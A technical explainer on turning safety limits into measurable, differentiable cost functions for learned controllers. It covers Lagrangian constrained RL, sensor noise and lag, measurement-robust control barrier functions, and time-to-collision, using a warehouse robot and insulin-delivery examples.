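# Choosing measurable and differentiable cost functions for safety constraints in learned control

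## How a safety limit enters a learned controller

A learned controller steers a machine by rules that a training process has adjusted, rather than rules that an engineer wrote. Many such controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts towards the actions that scored well. A safety limit such as "do not hit anyone" must be expressed as a number before the algorithm can use it. Software computes this number many times a second, and the algorithm changes the controller to raise or lower it. A poor choice of quantity can produce a controller that meets its numerical limit and still hurts people.

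A mobile robot carries goods across a warehouse floor where people also work, and it must not hit them. A laser scanner measures the distance to the surfaces around the robot, wheel sensors measure its speed, and a dispatch system gives it a destination. The robot sets a new speed and turning rate ten times a second.

The designer makes several choices to turn that requirement into a training signal. The harm to prevent is injury to a worker. The *constraint quantity* is the physical or estimated variable that the designer chooses to limit. Here it is the clearance, the signed distance from the robot's body to the nearest person, which is positive when the two are apart and negative when they overlap. A *cost function* turns the clearance at one time step into a number that is larger when things are less safe. A very simple one gives 1 whenever the clearance is under half a metre and 0 otherwise.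 An *aggregate* combines the costs of many time steps into a single number, for example their sum over a delivery, averaged over many deliveries. The *cost limit* is the largest value of the aggregate that the trained controller may have, for example five time steps per delivery, or half a second in total. The half metre and the five steps are illustrative figures and come from no safety standard. Later choices don't correct a mistake in an earlier one, so if clearance is the wrong quantity to constrain, a stricter cost limit will not fix the problem.

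### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical form for all this is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, which for the robot includes its own position and speed and those of the people nearby. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the trained function that maps what the controller observes to what it does. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a map from states to probability distributions over actions, so the same state can lead to different actions on different occasions. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, here a delivery of 1,000 time steps. The *reward* $r_t$ scores progress on the task at step $t$, such as metres gained towards the destination, and the cost $c_t$ is a second number that the designer keeps apart from it. Training has to solve

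$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,\qquad J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces and $d$ is the cost limit. Many papers also shrink later terms by a discount factor slightly below 1. Because the limit binds an average, one delivery may run over it if others stay under. Wachi and colleagues count this form among the most popular of the seven they review; others bound the probability of any violation, or require the limit to hold with certainty.

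Ordinary gradient-based training improves one number, and this problem has two. The Lagrangian merges them:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and changes $\lambda$, the *dual variable*, to lower $L$. Suppose a hasty policy earns a total reward of 80 and spends 12 steps per delivery too close to people, with $d=5$ and $\lambda=0.5$. Then $L = 80-0.5\times(12-5)=76.5$. A more careful policy that earns 75 and spends 3 steps too close gets $L = 75-0.5\times(3-5)=76$, so training moves the policy towards the hasty one.

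The dual variable now responds. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update in one line, with $\alpha$ as a step size:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.02$, the hasty policy raises $\lambda$ to $0.5+0.02\times(12-5)=0.64$. At that weight, the hasty policy scores 75.52 and the careful one 76.28, so training switches to favoring the careful policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation. The description fits because $\lambda$ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy meets it.

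The same update rule can make $\lambda$ swing back and forth. The careful policy is under the limit, so every update now subtracts 0.04 from $\lambda$. After three updates $\lambda$ is 0.52 and the hasty policy is ahead again. Real policies change gradually, so the swings are less abrupt, but they still occur. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the plain update behaves like the integral term of a classical feedback controller, which responds to accumulated error and so tends to overshoot. They damped the swings by adding terms for the violation's current size and rate of change.

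### Why not a fixed penalty

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave two reasons against training on reward minus a fixed weight $w$ times cost, even though this is simpler than using a dual variable. First, no one can check before training which weight corresponds to the safety level they want. Second, even a fixed weight that eventually leads to a safe policy does nothing to keep the policy safe during training. The second reason supports the Lagrangian method less than it seems to, since Achiam notes that this method also guarantees a policy within the limit only once training has converged.

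The first reason has good experimental support. Achiam trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and accumulated cost. With a weight of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. A usable weight, if there was one, lay in between, and testing each guess takes a full training run.

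Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example: minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$. Suppose a weighted penalty replaces the limit, so that the function to minimise is $\cos x + w\sin x$. This function is concave over the interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends whatever the weight. For any $w$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and the violation is as large as possible. For any $w$ above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the limit with room to spare but gives the worst possible value of the objective. The plain Lagrangian update also fails to settle on this problem. With damping of the kind that Stooke and colleagues introduced, it found the right answer at every limit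 that Ramirez and colleagues tried.

They also compared how hard the two schemes are to tune, on a classification task with a target of 70% for one average probability. None of 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude hit the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for the dual variable on the same grid did. They concede that a finer grid might well contain a good weight. Their other argument, which may be the most important one for a safety limit, is about accountability. Raising the limit from five steps to eight visibly relaxes a safety requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like tuning the software.

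A designer could instead penalise only the excess over $d$, which keeps the limit in the formula. But a smooth penalty such as the squared excess typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, according to *CSPO* (2026), and large weights can make gradients noisier and policies overcautious.

The fullest recent comparison of penalties and hard constraints on a control task is *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026). The task was to heat and ventilate a simulated building at the least cost in energy and carbon while keeping each room within a comfort band. The first tests used a planner that had a model of the building. On 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight scored 0.2% better than a hard constraint. On 48 new buildings the same weight scored 3.9% worse than the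 constraint, and in the Phoenix climate 11.6% worse, because the marginal cost of keeping rooms comfortable (its "shadow price") varies with building and climate. A warehouse operator who tunes a weight on one floor plan and then installs the robot on another should expect a similar decline.

They then trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policies trained with the fixed penalty never learned to keep rooms comfortable, even though the penalty's weight was about four times the shadow price, which in theory is more than enough. The Lagrangian version ended with the lowest total loss. These results come from only one simulator and two long runs per method. The Lagrangian runs also met their own comfort threshold only in rounds that simulated an almost empty building, and $\lambda$ climbed throughout. A multiplier that never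 stops growing often means that the constraint cannot be satisfied, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, and a fixed penalty gives no such warning.

Penalties suit preferences that may give way to performance, and Ramirez and colleagues reserve them for that use. When Chen and colleagues rescored their planner's runs with much less value placed on comfort, the penalty scored up to 28% better than the hard constraint, because full comfort was no longer worth the loss in performance. On the warehouse robot, a penalty is suitable for tyre wear but not for hitting people.

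### The benchmark convention

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning follows the format of Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues released in 2019. A robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes boxes among danger zones, fragile objects and moving obstacles. At every time step the simulator reports cost separately from reward. By default this is an indicator cost, 1 for an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, though some researchers instead use a graded cost that varies with how close or how deep the violation is. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, so a policy could meet the limit while acting unsafely in 2.5% of its steps. Averaged over 18 tasks, the Lagrangian version of PPO cut the excess over the limit to 2.6% of what unconstrained PPO produced, but lost about three quarters of the reward.

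Later benchmarks kept this format. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the tasks, and the example code in its *Basic Usage* documentation returns cost as a separate output of every simulation step, whereas Safety Gym had placed it in a dictionary of extra information. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) still counts a policy as safe when its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses the same limit with a binary cost. The shared limit makes papers comparable, but it does not represent an acceptable level of harm. No warehouse could accept 25 time steps of contact with workers per delivery, for example, and Ray and colleagues left the choice of an acceptable level to the designer of each system.

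Ray and colleagues also considered the objection that constraints may only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost, since people who can write a wrong reward can also write a wrong cost. They replied that a cost for striking a human stays relevant whatever the robot is building, and conjectured that such "don'ts" are therefore easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. That may be so, but the designer still has to get the cost right, because the dual variable enforces whatever cost it is given.

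### What a usable cost needs

Three properties matter in choosing a cost function. *Measurability* is whether engineers can obtain the constraint quantity where they need it, with known error and delay. *Fidelity* is how well the cost ranks situations by the harm that the constraint exists to prevent. *Optimisability* is whether the cost gives the training method gradients that are informative, stable and not too noisy. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy would change the cost fastest.

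For the warehouse robot, injury is a cost with perfect fidelity because it is the harm itself, but it is hard to measure during training. No one can let a half-trained robot injure people in order to count the injuries, and a simulator can report injuries only if someone has already modeled how impacts hurt bodies.

Contact is much easier to measure. A simulator detects it exactly, and a pressure-sensitive bumper detects it on the real machine. Its fidelity is fair, though a brush against a sleeve at walking pace counts the same as a crushed foot. However, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at contact and is flat on either side. Passing a worker with a centimetre to spare has the same cost as passing with three metres to spare, so the cost of a single near miss gives no information that the robot should have steered wider.

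Using the distance to the nearest person solves this problem. The laser scanner can estimate it at every step, and it changes smoothly as the robot moves, except for kinks where a different person becomes the nearest. But distance alone is an imperfect measure of the risk of injury. It ranks a robot that moves slowly past a standing worker at 20 centimetres as more dangerous than one that heads at full speed towards a worker 1.5 metres away, when the second is probably more dangerous.

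### Training, acceptance and monitoring

Designers can ease some of this conflict by using more than one safety metric. Otherwise, the same metric may be used to train the policy, to decide whether the finished policy is fit for use, and to monitor it in service.

Achiam's experiments separated the first two. The true cost was 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. For training, he made the cost smoother and stricter by adding a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps (20 for the four-legged robot). He then judged the policies by the true cost, and those trained on the stricter cost generally kept closer to the real limit. The training cost could therefore be an inexact measure of harm, as long as it led to policies that did well on the true cost.

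The heating study shows what can go wrong without that separation. Late in the Lagrangian runs, the discomfort that Chen and colleagues measured during training kept falling, while discomfort on held-out scenarios rose from 0.0004–0.0008 per step to 0.001–0.002. Acceptance tests for the warehouse robot therefore need floor plans and foot-traffic patterns that were not used in training. They can also use a cost with no useful gradient, such as a count of contacts, because nothing is optimised at that stage.

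Monitoring has the tightest restrictions on measurement. During training and simulated tests, the software has every person's exact position. On the warehouse floor, any slowdown or emergency stop has to be based only on the robot's scanner estimate of clearance, which is slightly out of date and misses anyone standing behind a shelf.

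## What can be measured, and when

Most quantities worth limiting are available at some stages of a controller's development and use but not at others. Sensors measure some directly, such as wheel speed or contact with a bumper. Software has to estimate others, such as clearance to a person, because a scanner returns distances to surfaces and a program must decide which surfaces are people. Some quantities, such as the exact position of a worker behind a shelf, are available only in a simulator. Others, such as whether someone was injured, are known only after the event.

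| How the quantity is known | Training | Acceptance | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed directly (bumper contact) | Yes, in simulation if contact is dangerous | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated from sensors (clearance to a visible person) | Yes, with realistic errors added | Yes, against a more accurate instrument | Yes, with a margin |
| Known only in a simulator (clearance to a hidden person) | Yes | In simulated tests only | No |
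| Known only after the event (injury) | Rarely: too few cases, too late | From past records | No, but it can expose faults in the monitor |

### Costs that exist only in a simulator

A cost that can be computed only in simulation can still work very well for training. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) used one to train part of a safety filter, which is software that overrides a controller's commands when they would break a limit. The training loss penalised violations measured at the robot's true simulated position, but the filter received only an estimated position and a bound on the estimate's error. It therefore learned how much extra room to leave for errors it could not observe, and it needed nothing from the simulator after training.

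The same cost limit is hard to enforce in service if the robot's sensors miss some of the cost. Suppose the warehouse policy spends five time steps per delivery within half a metre of a person, which is exactly its limit, and the scanner cannot see the workers involved in two of those steps. The robot's log will record only three. If the operator installs taller shelving and the hidden steps double to four, the true count rises to seven, but the log still records three, so nobody on site can tell that the robot has broken its limit.

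A partial remedy is to compute two costs in the simulator, the true cost and the one the robot's log would show. The designer trains on the true cost and bases the service alarm on the logged one. This works only while the simulator models the blind spots correctly, so the operator also needs occasional audits with an outside instrument, such as temporary ceiling cameras.

A monitor can sometimes bound a quantity it cannot measure. In *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems*, He and Tanaka (2022) considered a system whose danger score depends on variables that no sensor reports. They computed an upper bound on the score from the measured inputs and outputs alone, and a safety controller takes over when the bound gets close to the limit. This requires a model of the system with known limits on its uncertain parameters. No such model is available when an unknown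 number of people are behind a shelf.

Harm that appears only after the event can still reveal that a sensor had been wrong. Coucke-Haddad (2025), in *Diabète : des capteurs de glucose en continu rappelés d'urgence*, reported an urgent French recall of glucose sensors that gave false readings, with seven deaths recorded. A controller that keeps glucose readings within limits does not protect the patient when those readings are false.

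False alarms can also cause harm. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) describes insulin pumps that detected blockages where there were none and stopped delivering insulin until the user responded. The manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by late October 2026. Before making a detector more sensitive for safety, a designer should check what the machine does when the detector is triggered.

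### Delay: the case of insulin

Closed-loop insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor to a pump through a control algorithm. The harm to avoid is, above all, blood sugar that falls too low. But the sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which follows blood glucose with a lag. *Limits to the Evaluation of the Accuracy of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* gives the most widely accepted model of this, where $B$ is blood glucose, $I$ is glucose in the fluid and $\tau$ is about 11 minutes:

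$$\tau\,\frac{dI}{dt}=-I+B.$$

Suppose blood glucose falls at a steady rate $r$. After the initial transient, the solution is $I=B+r\tau$. If glucose falls by 2 mg/dL per minute, the gap is $2\times 11=22$ mg/dL. A constraint that the sensor reading stay above 70 mg/dL, a common threshold for low blood sugar, would first be violated when blood glucose was already 48 mg/dL. The gap vanishes when glucose is steady, so a validation study on resting patients could find the sensor accurate and miss the problem.

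Calibration matches the size of the sensor's swings to those in the blood but only partly reduces the lag, according to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, a review that puts the lag at 4 to 10 minutes in most studies. *Estimating Plasma Glucose from Interstitial Glucose* found published values from 0 to 45 minutes, though most researchers put it between 5 and 15. *The Diabits App for Smartphone-Assisted Predictive Monitoring of Glycemia* lists additional delays from the interval between readings (usually 5 minutes), the filtering of the signal, and the time before a correction affects the blood.

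Solving the model for the blood value, $B=I+\tau\,dI/dt$, and constraining that corrects for the lag, but estimating the slope from noisy readings amplifies their error. With readings 5 minutes apart, the corrected value is $I_k+\tfrac{11}{5}(I_k-I_{k-1})=3.2\,I_k-2.2\,I_{k-1}$. If each reading has an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the corrected value has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{3.2^2+2.2^2}\approx 3.9\,\sigma$. A 5 mg/dL sensor error becomes 19 mg/dL, nearly as large as the 22 mg/dL lag that the correction removes. Taking the slope over 15 minutes reduces the error to about 9 mg/dL, but averaging the trend over that period misses a recent turn.

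Any formula for the cost therefore has to trade delay against noise. A designer can train the policy in simulation, computing the cost from the true blood value while giving the policy only delayed, noisy readings and enough of their history to infer a trend. Training then favors policies that act before the reading reaches the limit. The warehouse robot has the same problem on a shorter timescale. If it closes on a worker at 1.5 m/s and its clearance estimate is 0.2 seconds old, the estimate is 30 cm too large.

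### How noise distorts a cost

If the standard error is 4 cm for the robot's own position and 3 cm for the worker's, and the two errors are independent, the robot's clearance estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$ cm. For more complicated quantities, *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) uses the same idea to first order, approximating the variance of a safety measure $h$ as $\nabla h^{\top}\Sigma\,\nabla h$, where $\nabla h$ is the measure's sensitivity to each input and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the input errors.

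Let the cost be the shortfall below the half-metre limit, $\max(0,v)$, where $v$ is the limit minus the clearance. The robot sits exactly at the limit, so $v=0$ and the true cost is zero. The sensor reports $v$ plus an error. Half the time the error makes the robot look further away and the cost stays at zero. The other half of the time it makes the robot look too close and the cost is positive. Nothing cancels. For a normally distributed error the average is

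$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,v+\text{error})]=v\,\Phi(v/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(v/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At $v=0$ this is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2 cm. With 5 cm to spare it is 0.4 cm, and with 10 cm to spare 0.04 cm. A real violation of 10 cm registers as 10.04 cm on average. The distortion is therefore concentrated near the limit, which is where a policy trained under a constraint tends to operate.

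During training, the dual variable responds to this phantom cost as it would to a real one. Suppose the robot passes people for 100 time steps per delivery and the cost limit is a total shortfall of 100 cm, or an average of 1 cm per step. A robot that stays exactly half a metre away measures a total shortfall of about 200 cm, so the dual variable rises until the robot keeps roughly 2.5 cm further away. With a 10 cm sensor error, the same cost limit makes the robot keep 9 cm further away than half a metre. With a simulator's perfect sensor, it lets the robot come an average of 1 cm too close. Sensor error therefore unintentionally changes the safety standard that the cost limit enforces.

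Measurement error has a larger effect on a cost that takes the worst moment of an episode. The expected maximum of 100 independent standard normal errors is about 2.5, so if the errors have a standard deviation of 5 cm, a robot that stays exactly on the limit for 100 steps will show an average worst violation of about 12.5 cm. Over 1,000 steps, the average is about 16 cm. An acceptance test that rejects any measured violation would reject this robot nearly every time, and longer tests would make it look worse.

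Adding 12.5 cm to the limit is not enough. If the controller holds the *measured* clearance at the limit plus a margin $m$, the true clearance falls below the limit whenever the error exceeds $m$. With $m=12.5$ cm, or 2.5 standard errors, the chance of a violation at one step is 0.6%, but the chance of at least one in 100 independent steps is $1-0.9938^{100}\approx 46\%$. Keeping that chance at 5% requires a per-step probability of about 0.0005, and therefore a margin of 3.3 standard errors, or 16.4 cm. For 1,000 steps, the margin must be 19.5 cm. Checking only a single measurement at the 95% level would give a margin of 8.2 cm.

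These figures assume that the errors are independent. Scanner readings a tenth of a second apart share much of their error, and a crooked scanner mount adds the same error to all of them. Shared error does not inflate the maximum in this way, but averaging many readings does not remove it. Margins need one allowance for random error, which depends on the number of steps, and another for constant bias, which engineers can detect only by comparing the scanner with a better instrument.

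A margin's effect can also vary by location. In simulations in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026), a filter that reacted more strongly to uncertainty near an obstacle was safer than one that reacted equally at all distances, even though the second was usually more cautious.

### Measurement-robust control barrier functions

A control barrier function, $h(x)$, is positive in safe states, and the controller must limit how fast $h(x)$ falls as it approaches zero. This rule may not keep the system safe if the controller applies it to an estimate $\hat x$ instead of the true state $x$. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) shows how much to tighten the rule to account for error in the estimate.

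They assume that the error $\hat x-x$, though unknown, lies in a known *error set*, which may depend on the current measurement. Let $\epsilon$ be the size of the largest error in that set. The ideal rule would demand an action that is safe for every true state consistent with the measurement, but a computer cannot easily check this many times a second. Dean and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition at the estimate alone. Write the rate of change of $h$ as $L_fh(x)+L_gh(x)\,u$, where $L_fh$ is the part that occurs without control and $L_gh\,u$ is the part due to action $u$. The condition is

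$$L_fh(\hat x)+L_gh(\hat x)\,u-\epsilon\,\big(K_f+K_\alpha+K_g\lVert u\rVert\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha(h(\hat x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function that sets how fast $h$ may fall. The constants $K_f$, $K_\alpha$ and $K_g$ are the most that $L_fh$, $\alpha(h)$ and $L_gh$ can change per unit of error in the state. The bracket times $\epsilon$ is the most that the margin in the ordinary condition can differ between the estimate and the true state. If the condition still holds at the estimate after subtracting this amount, the ordinary condition must hold at the true state.

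For a robot that drives straight at a standing worker, the robust rule subtracts a margin from the allowed speed. Let $h$ be the clearance $d$ minus 0.5 m, let $u$ be the speed, and let $\alpha(h)=h$ per second. The ordinary rule is $u\le \hat d-0.5$. Only $K_\alpha$ is nonzero, and it equals 1, so the robust rule is $u\le\hat d-0.5-\epsilon$. At an estimated clearance of 1.5 m with $\epsilon=0.2$ m, the top speed drops from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s. The $K_g$ term, which penalises large actions, matters when the error makes an action's effect uncertain.

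The condition can also be used to work out how accurate a sensor must be. For each state, Dean and colleagues derived the largest error at which a safe action is still certain to exist, then used it to calculate how many training examples a learned vision system needs near that state. States with little tolerance need denser data, so a dataset spread evenly over the warehouse would have more examples than necessary in open areas and too few in tight ones.

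The method was tested on a simulated Segway whose camera-based estimate came from a model trained on 800 images. The Segway left the safe set under the standard filter but stayed inside it under the robust filter with $\epsilon=0.2$. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just over the assumed bound, so the guarantee did not strictly cover that run.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, applied the method to a real Segway that had to stay within 2 m of its starting point. They used the true position from a motion-capture system to set an error bound of 0.4 m for the onboard camera. With the standard filter, the Segway crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds, but its estimated position stayed inside throughout, so a monitor using that estimate would have reported full compliance. With the robust filter, both the true and estimated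 positions stayed inside the limit.

### When the error bound is wrong

The guarantee depends on $\epsilon$, which designers usually choose from measurements under familiar conditions. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) trained a neural network to locate small round obstacles from simulated laser scans. A standard filter had no collisions with such obstacles, but it collided in 18% of 1,000 runs when they substituted much larger squares, triangles and stars. Fog and a new obstacle shape raised the collision rate of a simulated walking robot with a camera from 2% to 97%.

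Their remedy scales the margin with a score for how unfamiliar the current measurement is. Collisions fell to zero in both settings. With one way of computing the score, the vehicle reached its goal in 96% of runs; with another, the margins were so wide that it got stuck in 66%. The baseline filter had no margin, so the comparison does not show what the adaptive margin gains over a generous fixed one. In the more successful version, the computed bounds contained the true distance only 21% of the time, so the vehicle stayed safe in these tests without the valid error bound that the theorem requires.

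A bound can also be correct but too large to be useful. A filter that requires one action to be safe for every possible position may find none when an obstacle could be slightly to the left or right, so the robot hesitates in front of it. Rober and colleagues take the worst case only over the part of the condition that does not depend on the action, and evaluate the action's effect at the estimate. They also train a network to replace the worst-case calculation with a smaller margin. In a quadrotor simulation with large estimation errors, the standard filter collided in 17.7% of runs, and three robust filters that add a margin at the estimate collided in 3.8% to 15.7%. Neither of the new filters collided. A filter that covers the whole error set also had no collisions, but it took 45 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 for the learned version.

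On a real four-legged robot with drifting position estimates and a deliberate 15 cm bias, the learned filter was safe in all ten trials and the standard filter in seven of ten. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still occur with the same filter about a fifth of the time. The learned margin also has no formal guarantee. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) keeps the guarantee by using a smaller safe set for the estimate, chosen so that the true state must be safe whenever the estimate is inside it. This method still needs a trustworthy bound on the estimation error.

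### When the robot's own movements spoil the measurement

An error bound that holds in one place may fail in another, and the controller affects where the machine goes. Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, simulated a vehicle whose sensor error grew with the quantity it measured. They compared an estimator that assumed constant noise with one that modelled the growth. With the constant-noise estimator, the vehicle's tracking error was ten times larger, yet the estimated uncertainty was less than half as large. About 14% of runs with that estimator failed, and none failed with the other. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of modelling the growth, because the readings were also 10% too high on average and only the better estimator was given that information. The researchers also limited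 measurements to one every ten seconds to exaggerate the effect.

A learned policy can exploit missing measurements. If training assigns a cost only for people the scanner detects, driving behind shelves lowers the cost without making anyone safer. A missing measurement should therefore never count as zero cost. The designer can calculate the cost as if someone were standing in the nearest place where an unseen person might be, or separately constrain measurement quality.

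Gessow, Thorne and Lopez (2024), in *Information Control Barrier Functions*, take the second course for a robot's knowledge of its own position. Many robots locate themselves by least squares: they search for the position at which predicted measurements best match the real ones. The Hessian of the mismatch, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed position moves in each direction. If its smallest eigenvalue is near zero, there is a direction in which many positions fit almost equally well. In a long aisle with identical shelving, that direction runs along the aisle. Gessow and colleagues define the barrier

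$$h(x)=\lambda_{\min}(H(x))-\lambda_s,$$

and let the controller override any command that would take the smallest eigenvalue below the threshold $\lambda_s$.

Suppose a robot measures its distance to two beacons whose directions differ by an angle $\theta$. With suitable scaling, the eigenvalues are $1+\cos\theta$ and $1-\cos\theta$, and the position error in the worst direction is the range error divided by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$. With a 5 cm range error and beacons at right angles, the position error is 5 cm. At 10 degrees apart, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.015 and the error is 41 cm. Keeping the error under 10 cm requires a threshold of $\lambda_s=0.25$, which means staying where the angle is between about 41 and 139 degrees. The information constraint therefore determines the position error, here 10 cm, that the margin in the clearance constraint must allow for.

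The same example shows the method's main mathematical difficulty. A barrier function needs a derivative, but the smallest eigenvalue, $1-|\cos\theta|$, has a kink at 90 degrees, where the two eigenvalues cross. Gessow and colleagues offer two solutions. One replaces the minimum with a smooth function that never exceeds it, which also makes the controller smooth. The other adds constraints that keep the eigenvalues a small distance apart. In simulations with three beacons, both kept the robot where it could locate itself. The smooth version was more conservative, and in the test with distance measurements it took 0.7 milliseconds per step, compared with 36 for the other. Both need a model that predicts how measurements will change as the robot moves. Such a model is easy to build for beacons at known positions but much harder for a laser scan of a busy warehouse.

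Results on real scans also cast doubt on the eigenvalue itself. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) uses it to detect when laser-based positioning has become unreliable, which the paper treats as inevitable in places such as lawns and long tunnels. But in a tunnel test in *LiLi* (2026), a detector based on the Hessian failed at the cluttered entrance, and the robot lost its position and corrupted its map. With another detector, which perturbs the alignment of the scans, the robot completed the route. A robot that steers by the eigenvalue could therefore enter such a place while still satisfying the constraint.

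Information and clearance can also conflict, for instance when the best landmark in an aisle is beside a crowded packing bench. *Conflict-Aware Active Perception and Control in 3D Gaussian Splatting Fields* (2026) combines barrier constraints that turn a camera towards informative views with constraints on collision risk. For the warehouse robot, clearance takes priority. It can give up the better view, slow down and widen its margin, because stopping with a poor position estimate is less dangerous than driving into the bench.

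## Whether the measured quantity tracks the harm

A robot with perfect sensors could always respect its clearance limit and still injure someone, because clearance doesn't measure injury. The cost can be low in a dangerous situation, such as a fast approach that is still outside the limit. This is a *miss*. It can also be high in a harmless situation, such as a slow pass at close range, which is a *false alarm*.

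A false alarm lowers the reward because the robot avoids an aisle it could have used safely, and somebody notices that deliveries have slowed down. A miss doesn't show up in the training metrics, because the policy receives no penalty for the dangerous situation. If the dangerous behavior is also faster, training moves the policy towards it.

### Three checks before training

To check whether a cost tracks the harm, a designer needs a record of situations with known outcomes, such as incident reports, video that safety staff have reviewed, or simulated collisions.

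The simplest check is ranking. Pick one harmful and one harmless situation at random and see whether the harmful one has the higher cost. The fraction of pairs that come out right is the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Take four invented situations from the warehouse:

| Outcome | Clearance | Closing speed | Clearance ÷ closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
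| Harmful | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 s |
| Harmful | 0.4 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.5 s |
| Harmless | 0.2 m | 0.1 m/s | 2.0 s |
| Harmless | 3.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 3.0 s |

Clearance gets two of the four pairs right, an AUC of 0.5. Dividing clearance by closing speed gets all four right.

A cost function can rank situations correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated, meaning that the same cost corresponds to different rates of harm in different settings. If half a metre of clearance is ten times as dangerous in the loading bay as in the packing area, a single cost limit will be too lax in the loading bay or too strict in the packing area, even if clearance ranks situations perfectly within each.

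The most severe incidents need to be checked one by one, because they are too few to have much effect on an average. Suppose 98 of 100 recorded incidents are bumps and two are crushed feet. A cost function that ranks every bump above every harmless pass, but ranks both crushed feet below every harmless pass, still has an AUC of 0.98.

All three checks use situations that earlier drivers or controllers produced. A trained policy will produce others, so the designer has to repeat the checks on its behaviour.

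### Time-to-collision

Road-safety researchers have studied this problem for half a century, because crashes are too rare to wait for. They use *surrogate safety measures*, quantities computed from ordinary traffic that are supposed to indicate crash risk. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the last column of the table above. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, give the standard definition for one vehicle behind another. With $g$ as the gap and $\Delta v$ as the speed at which it closes,

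$$\text{TTC}=\begin{cases} g/\Delta v & \text{if } \Delta v>0,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed, can be long even when one car follows another at a very dangerous distance. A car at 20 m/s that is 15 metres behind a car at 15 m/s has a TTC of 3 seconds. If it is instead 2 metres behind a car at 19.9 m/s, the closing speed is 0.1 m/s and the TTC is 20 seconds. The TTC rises to 200 seconds if the car in front is moving at 19.99 m/s, and it is infinite at equal speeds. But if the car in front brakes at 6 m/s², the gap is gone in 0.8 seconds, before most drivers could react.

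Time-to-collision (TTC), the gap $g$ divided by the closing speed $\Delta v$, is very sensitive to sensor error when the closing speed is small. With a 2-metre gap and a true closing speed of 0.1 m/s, an error of 0.05 m/s in either direction puts the TTC anywhere from 13 to 40 seconds. A designer can avoid this by using the reciprocal, $\Delta v/g$, which falls smoothly to zero with the closing speed, though it needs a cap near contact. But the reciprocal still gives no penalty for tailgating at a matched speed.

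The definition above can also miss collisions because it covers motion along only one line, and even a two-dimensional version can fail when vehicles point in different directions. Behera and colleagues simulated an articulated lorry cutting in front of a car. The existing two-dimensional formula identified 7 of 15 sideswipe collisions, while a version that tracked the headings of the tractor and trailer separately identified 14. A warehouse robot that tows a cart has the same problem.

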